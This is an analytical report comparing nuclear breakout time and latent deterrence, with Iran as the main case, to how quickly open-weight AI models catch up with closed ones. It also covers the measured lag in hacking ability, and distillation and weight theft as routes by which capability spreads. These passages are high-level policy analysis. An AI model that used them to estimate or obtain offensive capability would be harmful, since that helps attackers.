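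South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004, nearly five years after the country signed it (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*, 2004). That August, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea told the agency that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. According to the IAEA (2004), the government said it had not known about the experiments. Dawn reported that the scientists had made only about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, at an average of about 10 per cent, although a tiny amount reached 77 per cent. The total was less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity. The IAEA's board called the failure to report "of serious concern", but it found no sign that the experiments had continued.

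The protocol revealed work that ordinary safeguards had missed for four years, and did so while the quantities were still trivial. But South Korea volunteered the information. The case shows that requiring states to declare more can work with a government that wants to stay in good standing. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a government determined to deceive them.

### Why measurement was possible, and whether it will remain so

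Outsiders could measure progress towards a bomb because fissile material is scarce and usually takes large plants to make. The treaty also required states to declare their material and plants, so inspectors started with a list of places and quantities to check. Production normally took months, which gave other governments time to react.

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent cut the warning time from months to days. Any current estimate of its breakout time is also partly guesswork, because inspectors have lost access to the sites attacked in June 2025. One plant at Isfahan was due for its first inspection on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

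Allison and Herzog ask whether new technology could make secret programmes everywhere harder to find. 3D printing might let a state make centrifuge parts without conspicuous factories or imports, and AI might replace some of the experts the state would otherwise need. AI can also help inspectors, for example by searching satellite images and trade records.

The model starts concealment at a score of 20 and detection at 50. The concealment score rises smoothly, because companies develop the underlying technology for other reasons, and levels off at 120. The detection score rises in two small steps over ten years, because governments have usually upgraded detection only after a crisis. In the model, states attempt a secret weapons programme once every 20 years on average. The chance of catching one depends on the gap between the two scores, but never falls below 10 per cent.

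The table gives the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years. In the last column, governments make three larger upgrades to detection, starting in the first year.

| Initial pace of concealment | With ordinary upgrades | With larger, earlier upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles about every three years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubles about every two years | 23% | 12% |
| Doubles every seven months | 33% | 32% |

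In another version, states try up to four times as often once concealment is far ahead. The 33 per cent then rises to 76 per cent, and the larger upgrades reduce it only to 59 per cent.

Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. They chose the scores themselves, and they leave out the alliances and rivalries that lead states to want a bomb. Some of the results also follow directly from their assumptions. Even the larger upgrades raise detection only to 82, while concealment can reach 120, so concealment will overtake detection if it improves fast enough. A more useful result is that when concealment is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. If concealment improves at the fastest rate, Allison and Herzog would rely more on export controls, limits on the release of AI model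 weights, and efforts to give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

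## Does standing at the threshold make a state safer?

In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned other countries that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that they could prevent this by keeping the peace. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plutonium plant outside Belgrade, but no bomb. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann (2024) calls this latent nuclear deterrence, a strategy in which a state without nuclear weapons tries to discourage threats through its ability to build them.

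If the strategy works, a state can get some of the protection of a bomb without the drawbacks of having one. Levite and Dalton cite the view, allegedly held by some Israeli leaders, that a bomb "only a screwdriver away" deters nearly as well as one on open display. Critics such as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the mere ability to build weapons would not deter anyone and would make the world less stable.

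### How a state might deter without a weapon

Any deterrent threat has to meet three requirements. The defender must be able to hurt an attacker or deny it what it wants, and the attacker must think there is some chance that the defender will do so. The attacker must also expect to avoid the punishment by holding back, because otherwise the threat gives it no reason to hold back. Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without a bomb might meet these requirements.

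| Form of deterrence | What the state threatens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By proliferation | To build nuclear weapons if others act against it | The punishment is mild, and others may expect a bomb anyway |
| By delayed attack | To build a weapon during a war and then use it | The attacker may win, or destroy the programme, first |
| By doubt | To strike at once with a weapon it might already have | The suspicion may itself provoke an attack |

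Leaders have openly threatened to build nuclear weapons. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would get nuclear weapons if Israel did. Israel probably assembled its first bomb in 1967, but Egypt never built one. Saudi leaders now make a similar threat about Iran.

Japan is Fuhrmann's example of deterrence by delayed attack. No serious analyst thinks Japan has a bomb, but in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it could have a crude one within a year. China and North Korea therefore have to consider that a long conflict with Japan could turn nuclear.

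Iraq tried something closer to deterrence by doubt. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein started a crash programme to build a first weapon by April 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, feared that Iraq might already have one. The coalition attacked anyway and had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991.

Much of the difficulty is that any punishment would be delayed. An attacker may not think that far ahead, or may expect to win before the defender can build a bomb. Germany and the Soviet Union took little more than a month to conquer Poland in 1939, and Fuhrmann doubts that any state without nuclear weapons could build one fast enough to stop a conquest like that. Building a bomb would also be expensive, bring sanctions and damage the defender's alliances, so an attacker may not believe the threat. A rival may even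 attack before the defender can build one. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

### When the threat is believable

Fuhrmann thinks a state can overcome these problems under three conditions. Two of them are that it has plants that can make fissile material and that other governments know about them. Such plants shorten the delay, but they are hard to build. Of 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, only seven succeeded, and they took 15 years on average to get a large plant. A government that pays for a plant and puts up with the foreign pressure that follows shows that it is serious about keeping the option. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but other governments worried only about Argentina because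 it was working on fissile material and Belgium had stopped.

The stakes must also be high. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody had reason to think that Japan would build a bomb in response, but they would have had reason if Russia had invaded.

Finally, the state must reassure others that it will not build a bomb as long as they leave it alone. It can join the NPT, accept inspections and avoid work that only a weapon requires, such as preparing a test site. Reassurance matters most when a state deters by threatening to build, because an opponent who expects a bomb in any case gains nothing by holding back. But a state that convinces everyone it has no bomb gives up deterrence by doubt.

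Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied a related strategy, in which states use the prospect of a bomb to win concessions from the United States. He argues that their bargaining power peaks at a moderate level of latency. A state needs enough latency to make its threat believable, but if it has too much, others won't believe its promise to stop because they expect it to build the bomb whatever they offer.

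Some countries did gain from early nuclear efforts. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the United States helped it with civilian nuclear energy and tacitly promised to protect it. Italy gave up a joint project with France and Germany and gained a role in NATO's arrangements for sharing American nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann thinks a state that can already make fissile material still has effective ways to show restraint, whereas Volpe thinks a convincing signal would by then require too great a sacrifice. Iran's history gives Volpe some support. When Iran began trading limits on its nuclear programme for relief from sanctions in 2013, its breakout time was still two to three months. By 2025 it was about a week, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. But different leaders were in power by then, so Iran's greater latency may not explain the change in outcome.

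### What the statistics show

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) examined whether latency generally works as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip, or mostly attracts sanctions and preventive strikes. They treated states as latent if they had enrichment or reprocessing plants, and compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also expected, eight years before the first strikes, that Iran's latency would do its economy and security more harm than good.

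Two years earlier, however, Fuhrmann and Tkach had reported preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to become targets in military disputes.

In *Reaping Rewards*, a later chapter of the same book, Fuhrmann (2024) studied what changes when a state first becomes latent. This helps to separate the effect of latency from lasting differences between countries such as Japan and Iran. He measured deadly military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops. He added 20 case studies of what leaders thought about the strategy.

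NSI's *Influence Without Arms*, a summary of a 2025 talk, reports that the effects of nuclear latency depended on how a state behaved. Latent states with restrained programmes tended to benefit, and their adversaries were more likely to adopt policies those states favoured. States that were actively pursuing weapons met entrenched opposition and risked preventive strikes.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Mehta and Whitlark drew a conclusion about latency in general, while Fuhrmann asked when it helps. He complains that earlier tests, including his own with Tkach, did not identify the conditions for success. If latency helps restrained states and harms those racing for a bomb, an average across both groups could easily show no deterrent effect.

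But dividing states by their restraint creates another problem, because states with few enemies or a strong ally find restraint easiest, and their relations with other countries might have improved anyway. With only about 30 latent states on record, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from latency. The evidence that pursuing weapons harms a state is easier to accept, because its rivals have an obvious reason to act against it.

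### Iran's threshold and two wars

By 2024 Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level with no clear civilian use. That February Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of its atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security". He compared the programme to a car for which Iran had made the engine and the gearbox. Iranian officials insisted the NPT allowed everything they had done. In 2025 US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

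According to Reuters, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing the next day. The campaign, which the United States joined, lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, striking Tehran and other cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and shut the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and the memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. The memorandum gave Iran and the United States 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they reached no deal by the 17 August deadline.

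The ceasefire did not hold completely. *Proliferation News October 8, 2026* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) excerpts an Atlantic article that described "months of on-again, off-again fighting" followed by several quiet weeks. President Trump then promised not to attack before the midterm elections in November.

Neither government seems in a hurry to negotiate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Vice President Vance wrote to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, welcomed the letter but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, and he told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. In early December Araghchi said Iran was still ready to talk. According to Xinhua, he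 wanted the United States either to meet Iran's seven demands or to take steps to build trust first.

#### The missing uranium

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain what has happened to its enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent as of 13 June 2025. The agency can't establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

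Much of the uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. In November 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance and asked for access as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency fears that Iran is moving some of the uranium towards the enrichment plant it declared in 2025, which inspectors have never seen.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors' only visits in the previous quarter were to the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press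 TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but the underlying worry is plausible. A government that expects more air strikes has a reason to hide its uranium, whether or not it wants a bomb.

This secrecy may give Iran some deterrence by doubt, because an attacker can no longer be sure what would survive a strike or what Iran is doing with it. But Fuhrmann thinks doubt is especially likely to provoke an attack. Secrecy also makes it much harder for Iran to prove that it is holding back.

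### Why latency did not protect Iran

#### Latency invited the attacks

One explanation is that Iran's nuclear capability brought on the attacks. Mehta and Whitlark's results would lead us to expect this, and the targets struck in June 2025 fit it well.

The strikes also count against part of Fuhrmann's theory. He argued in 2024 that enrichment plants make a preventive attack less attractive, because a country that has them usually has many sites, some underground, and because bombing a working plant could spread radioactive material. Iran had at least five known sites, including an enrichment plant buried about 300 feet under a mountain at Fordow, but Israel and the United States bombed its working plants anyway. Fuhrmann's warning that bombing can't remove a country's expertise is better supported.

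But latency alone doesn't explain the timing. In 2022, US officials put Iran's breakout time at about a week, but the first strikes came three years later. When the 2026 war began, the main enrichment plants were already in ruins, and the attackers' targets went well beyond nuclear sites. Iran also had other conflicts with both attackers. Levite and Dalton suggest that Iran used its threshold status as cover for lower-level attacks on its opponents, implying that it might build a bomb if they hit back too hard. A state that does this gives its opponents more reasons to attack.

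#### Iran failed to reassure

Another explanation is that Iran had the capability but did not convince others that it would stop short of building a bomb. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, an August review of his own argument, Fuhrmann (2026) stands by the three conditions. He still thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are particularly well placed to benefit from latency. All three can make fissile material, and few foreign observers believe that any of them is secretly building a bomb.

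By that standard, Iran clearly met the condition on fissile material and did badly on reassurance. Its stock of 60 per cent uranium had no convincing civilian purpose, and Salehi's boast made the programme look more like preparation for a weapon. The boast may have been meant to strengthen deterrence, but it also gave Iran's enemies a reason to act soon.

This explanation fits the facts better than the idea that latency always invites attack, since nobody has bombed Japan's plutonium plants. But Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are also American allies, so the comparison can't show whether restraint protects them or they were fairly safe to begin with.

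Iran is also not solely to blame for the failure. It accepted strict limits and inspections in 2015, and the United States left the deal three years later, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Deterrence and bargaining both depend on the other side's promise to hold back in return. An Iranian leader might reasonably doubt that any amount of reassurance from Iran would have made the other side keep such a promise.

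#### Iran stopped too soon

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that Iran should have built the bomb. Levite and Dalton think leaders in Tehran may reasonably conclude that stopping short left them exposed. North Korea built nuclear weapons and its government is still in place. Iraq and Libya lost their programmes, and foreign forces later helped overthrow their governments. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory, and Russia invaded it.

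A finished arsenal would probably have made the United States more cautious about attacking Iran, but it would not have ruled out every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, even though Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons.

The larger difficulty is that Iran would first have had to get from the threshold to an arsenal. US officials estimated in 2022 that making a weapon would take about a year, and foreign intelligence agencies might well have noticed the work. Evidence that Iran was building a weapon would have given Israel and the United States a stronger reason to strike than they had in 2025. North Korea survived this period, but that doesn't show Iran would have.

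Iran's leaders may still find the argument persuasive, because Iran stopped short of building a bomb and was attacked. The attacks have made it harder for Iran to build one, but they have also given it a stronger reason to want one.

### The hedging debates of 2026

Other governments are now rethinking their options. Levite and Dalton think the war with Iran might convince some of them that only actual weapons are enough, and lead others to reconsider the risks of approaching the threshold. American allies, however, worry mainly that the United States will stop protecting them, which gives them a reason to hedge, whatever they conclude about Iran.

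Polish President Karol Nawrocki has said that Poland should pursue a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". He could mean either Polish weapons or a larger role in an ally's nuclear plans. Poland would have to build plants to produce fissile material before it could make the kind of threat Fuhrmann describes.

Finland's parliament changed the nuclear energy law in June 2026 to remove a categorical ban on nuclear weapons. Finland is still a member of the NPT and has promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, so the change is a smaller step towards a Finnish bomb than it may sound. But it shows that a government can loosen a domestic restriction without having any of the plants that analysts use to measure latency.

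Japan already has the plants, so its debate is about political limits. In 2025 its prime minister announced a review of the three non-nuclear principles, which met opposition at home. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has since called for a discussion of nuclear weapons "without taboos and without excluding options", according to a Washington Times article excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 1, 2026* (2026). Such talk might make China more cautious, or it might weaken the reputation for restraint that Fuhrmann considers one of Japan's main advantages.

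Many politicians and some former officials in South Korea openly want "nuclear latency", meaning the capability to develop nuclear weapons. Latency could not deter North Korea from getting a bomb, because North Korea already has one. Fuhrmann doubts that even strong reassurance would have kept North Korea from pursuing a bomb before its first test in 2006, since it was more worried about the United States than about South Korea.

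A latent capability might help South Korea more in its dealings with Washington, because the prospect of a South Korean bomb could help it win firmer promises of protection. Volpe studied this kind of bargaining. It carries the same risk as in the 1970s, when American officials called the whole relationship into question over South Korea's planned reprocessing plant.

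## How far has near-frontier AI spread?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about two to seven months, depending on who measures the lag and which skills they test. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which checks countries' declarations and weighs their nuclear material, so analysts rely on test scores and release dates, which are mostly public.

### How analysts measure the lag

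The simplest method is to compare release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first publicly available closed model reached a given score each major open-weight model with that score was released. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which performed at the same level. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Among earlier releases, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

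An open-weight model's lag behind the closed frontier is shortest on the day it comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model published by 3 December, but its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accounts for this growth by averaging the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far and measured the time since the closed frontier was last not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that it is ahead. If its estimated score has to be higher than the closed frontier's, the average lag is six months.

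Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, another research group, which times how long people take to do a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The task length for open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, fast enough to catch up in less than a year. Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and the other measurements show no such rapid convergence.

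Several groups have measured the lag in hacking ability. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model on hacking and general skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give an October result for its successor, GLM-5.3. The result comes from an index that Epoch AI originally built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks.

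| Measured by | Skills | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
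| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

A model can be close to the frontier in general but far behind it in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but when the British and American institutes tested it together, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, according to the news site The Decoder. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Together, these results don't show whether dangerous skills spread more slowly than general ones.

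How far GLM-5.2 trails closed models also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

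The choice of benchmark can make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history, because nearly every current model may pass an old test, while a new test may be too hard for any older model.

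These problems make it hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI reported that the lag in general ability averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Both trends could be real, since they concern different skills. But Epoch's first average covers almost three years and its second only five months, and a few releases could account for a one-month change.

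A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. The average gap Epoch measured in early 2026 was eight points on its index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. In a later trial, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, where closed models did best.

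### The longer lag behind unreleased models

All of these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Its developer has had it for longer, because testing and preparation come between training and release. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners 13 days before the public got it, and must have had it internally before that. Epoch also notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

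The lag behind the best model in existence is therefore the public lag plus the time a company kept an equally good model private. If, for example, Anthropic had a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four months behind rather than the published 64 days. Outsiders rarely know how long the private period lasted. A government that learns of a new capability only at release has already lost that time to prepare.

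### How capability spreads

#### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads a capability fastest because only one developer has to pay for the training. Other people download the weights, and hosting companies run the model for customers who lack suitable hardware. Some users fine-tune it for their own purposes and publish the result. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight by August 2026. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

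The lag between the closed frontier and the best open-weight model depends heavily on the decisions of a few companies, because a single company can shorten it by publishing its model's weights. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one was about six months behind. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing their best models, the lag would have been roughly twice as long.

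Publishing weights does not give others the ability to train a similar model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. People who download such a model can use and alter it, but they would have to work out much of the method themselves to build its successor.

#### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given level of ability also becomes cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with the formula *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. The function *f*ₕ gives the number of operations those dollars buy, which depends on the price and speed of chips. The function *f*ₐ gives the performance *p* of a model trained with that many operations, which depends on the quality of the algorithms.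 Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together these rates would halve the cost of training about every six and a half months, or cut it by a factor of 160 in four years. The actual fall was similar. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

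Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch's index with less than a sixth of the training compute.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level for the same money. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which had applied them to training data.

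Suppose a capability costs $64 million to train and the cost halves every year. A developer with $8 million could afford it after three years. By then, a developer with $64 million could train a model that would have cost $512 million at the start. By the time small developers reach the old frontier, the largest ones have moved past it, so the richest companies tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

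In practice the leaders also increase their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Pilz and colleagues think this widens the largest developers' lead. The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs could identify handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so further investment gained the leaders very little and everyone else could catch up.

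The access effect is the more worrying of the two for safety. To break into a hospital's computers, an attacker needs only a model skilled enough to do so, however much better the newest models are. The access effect also means that a compute threshold fixed in law will miss a growing number of capable models over time.

#### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer skip some of the work of discovery. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model through its ordinary paid service, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. The stronger model's owner sees only a customer making many requests, and the developer can spread those requests over many accounts.

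The Decoder raises distillation, in which a model learns mainly from another model's answers, as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If closed models refuse most requests for working attacks, a developer who trains on their answers would collect few examples of expert hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and a developer could make up for the weakness with training of its own.

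#### Stolen weights

A thief can get a closed model without waiting for an open-weight model to match it. The thief can break into the developer's network or recruit an employee, then copy the weights and run them elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

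Theft could eliminate the lag for whoever has the stolen copy, and the stolen model could even be one that the developer never meant to release. The theft would not show up in the published figures, because a thief has good reason to keep the copy secret. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

#### Staff who move

Leading companies used to publish their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues judged that by then efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. These employees know which approaches worked and which failed, so they can save a new employer much expensive trial and error.

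AI researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, much as A. Q. Khan spread centrifuge technology, although changing jobs is usually legal. Khan's designs were of little use to Libya without engineers, and an AI researcher can likewise do little for an employer without chips and capable colleagues.

### Who has which kind of AI

The easiest way to use near-frontier AI is through a company's service, which requires only an account that the company is willing to keep open. Model weights are nearly as widespread, since anyone with a good internet connection and about a terabyte of storage can download a model close in size to the largest open-weight ones.

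Running such a model is harder. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs more than a terabyte of fast memory. That is several times what one data-centre chip holds, and the operator has to split the model across linked chips. Universities, medium-sized companies and well-funded criminal groups could buy this equipment. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

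People with only a home computer face a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Many users can rent hardware instead of owning it. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with closed models. However, renting gives the hosting company a chance to notice misuse, which it wouldn't have if users ran the models on their own machines.

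Running many thousands of copies of a model takes a large share of the world's chips, and a few countries have most of them. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so a country whose stock of chips doesn't grow is quickly falling behind.

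Even fewer countries can train a model near the frontier. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China are some months behind them, as are a few other American companies, such as Amazon. By this count, roughly ten companies in two countries can train a near-frontier model.

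Other countries can train models from scratch, but not ones close to the frontier. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The French company Mistral has published open-weight models for years. Neither made any of the leading models in these measurements.

Hardware alone doesn't decide who can compete. Amazon designs its own AI chips and is based in the country with the most computing capacity, yet its model Ergo was about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese developers may have made up for fewer chips with better methods, distillation or both, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

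### The lag and breakout time

Breakout time and the lag are both estimates of how long everyone else has to react, but breakout time begins only if a government decides to build a bomb. Iran apparently had not decided to, even when its breakout time had fallen to about a week.

The lag ends without any such decision. A company makes its model better at programming because customers will pay for that, and the model also becomes better at finding software flaws. The company then publishes the weights for ordinary commercial reasons. Someone who wants to attack a hospital can download them that day, without any earlier preparation that an intelligence agency could have noticed.

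Breakout time is also a forecast, whereas the lag between closed and open-weight models is a measurement of the past. The lag is the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched, and today's best closed model may stay ahead for more or less time than that.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of four to seven months could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. On Epoch's hacking index, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165. Six months after their release, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached 160, while the best closed model had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so the real gap between GLM-5.3 and the April models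 may have been smaller or larger than the gap in their scores.

A state can lengthen its breakout time by shipping out uranium and disconnecting centrifuges, as Iran agreed to do in 2015. AI developers could lengthen the lag for future models by guarding their weights better or publishing later, but not for a model whose weights are already public.

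## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Some critics think AI differs so much from nuclear technology that governments should drop the comparison, while other researchers still use it for limited purposes. Their disagreement helps show which nuclear lessons apply to AI.

### What researchers borrow

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works use quite different parts of that history.

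| Problem in AI | What researchers borrow | A typical lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early control of a new technology | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the early Cold War | Secrecy gives a shorter lead than its supporters hope |
| Rivalry between states | Deterrence, arms races and control of key materials | Rivals may hold back if each can damage the other's AI projects |
| International agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Hardware is easier to check than software |
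| Safety rules at home | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, infer that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first American bombs. Soviet spies penetrated the project, so he argues that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead later.

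Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can use it to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to identify policies that probably won't work for AI, and to get ambitious proposals considered.

This defence of studying nuclear history is sound but modest. A government deciding whether to restrict chips or inspect laboratories needs to know whether the measure would work, and none of these uses settles that. Hatz's sample also leans towards writers who find the comparison worthwhile, because she left out works that discuss it without examining a nuclear case or theory in some depth.

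### The case against the comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for AI policy. They were answering people such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has cited the IAEA as an example for governing AI.

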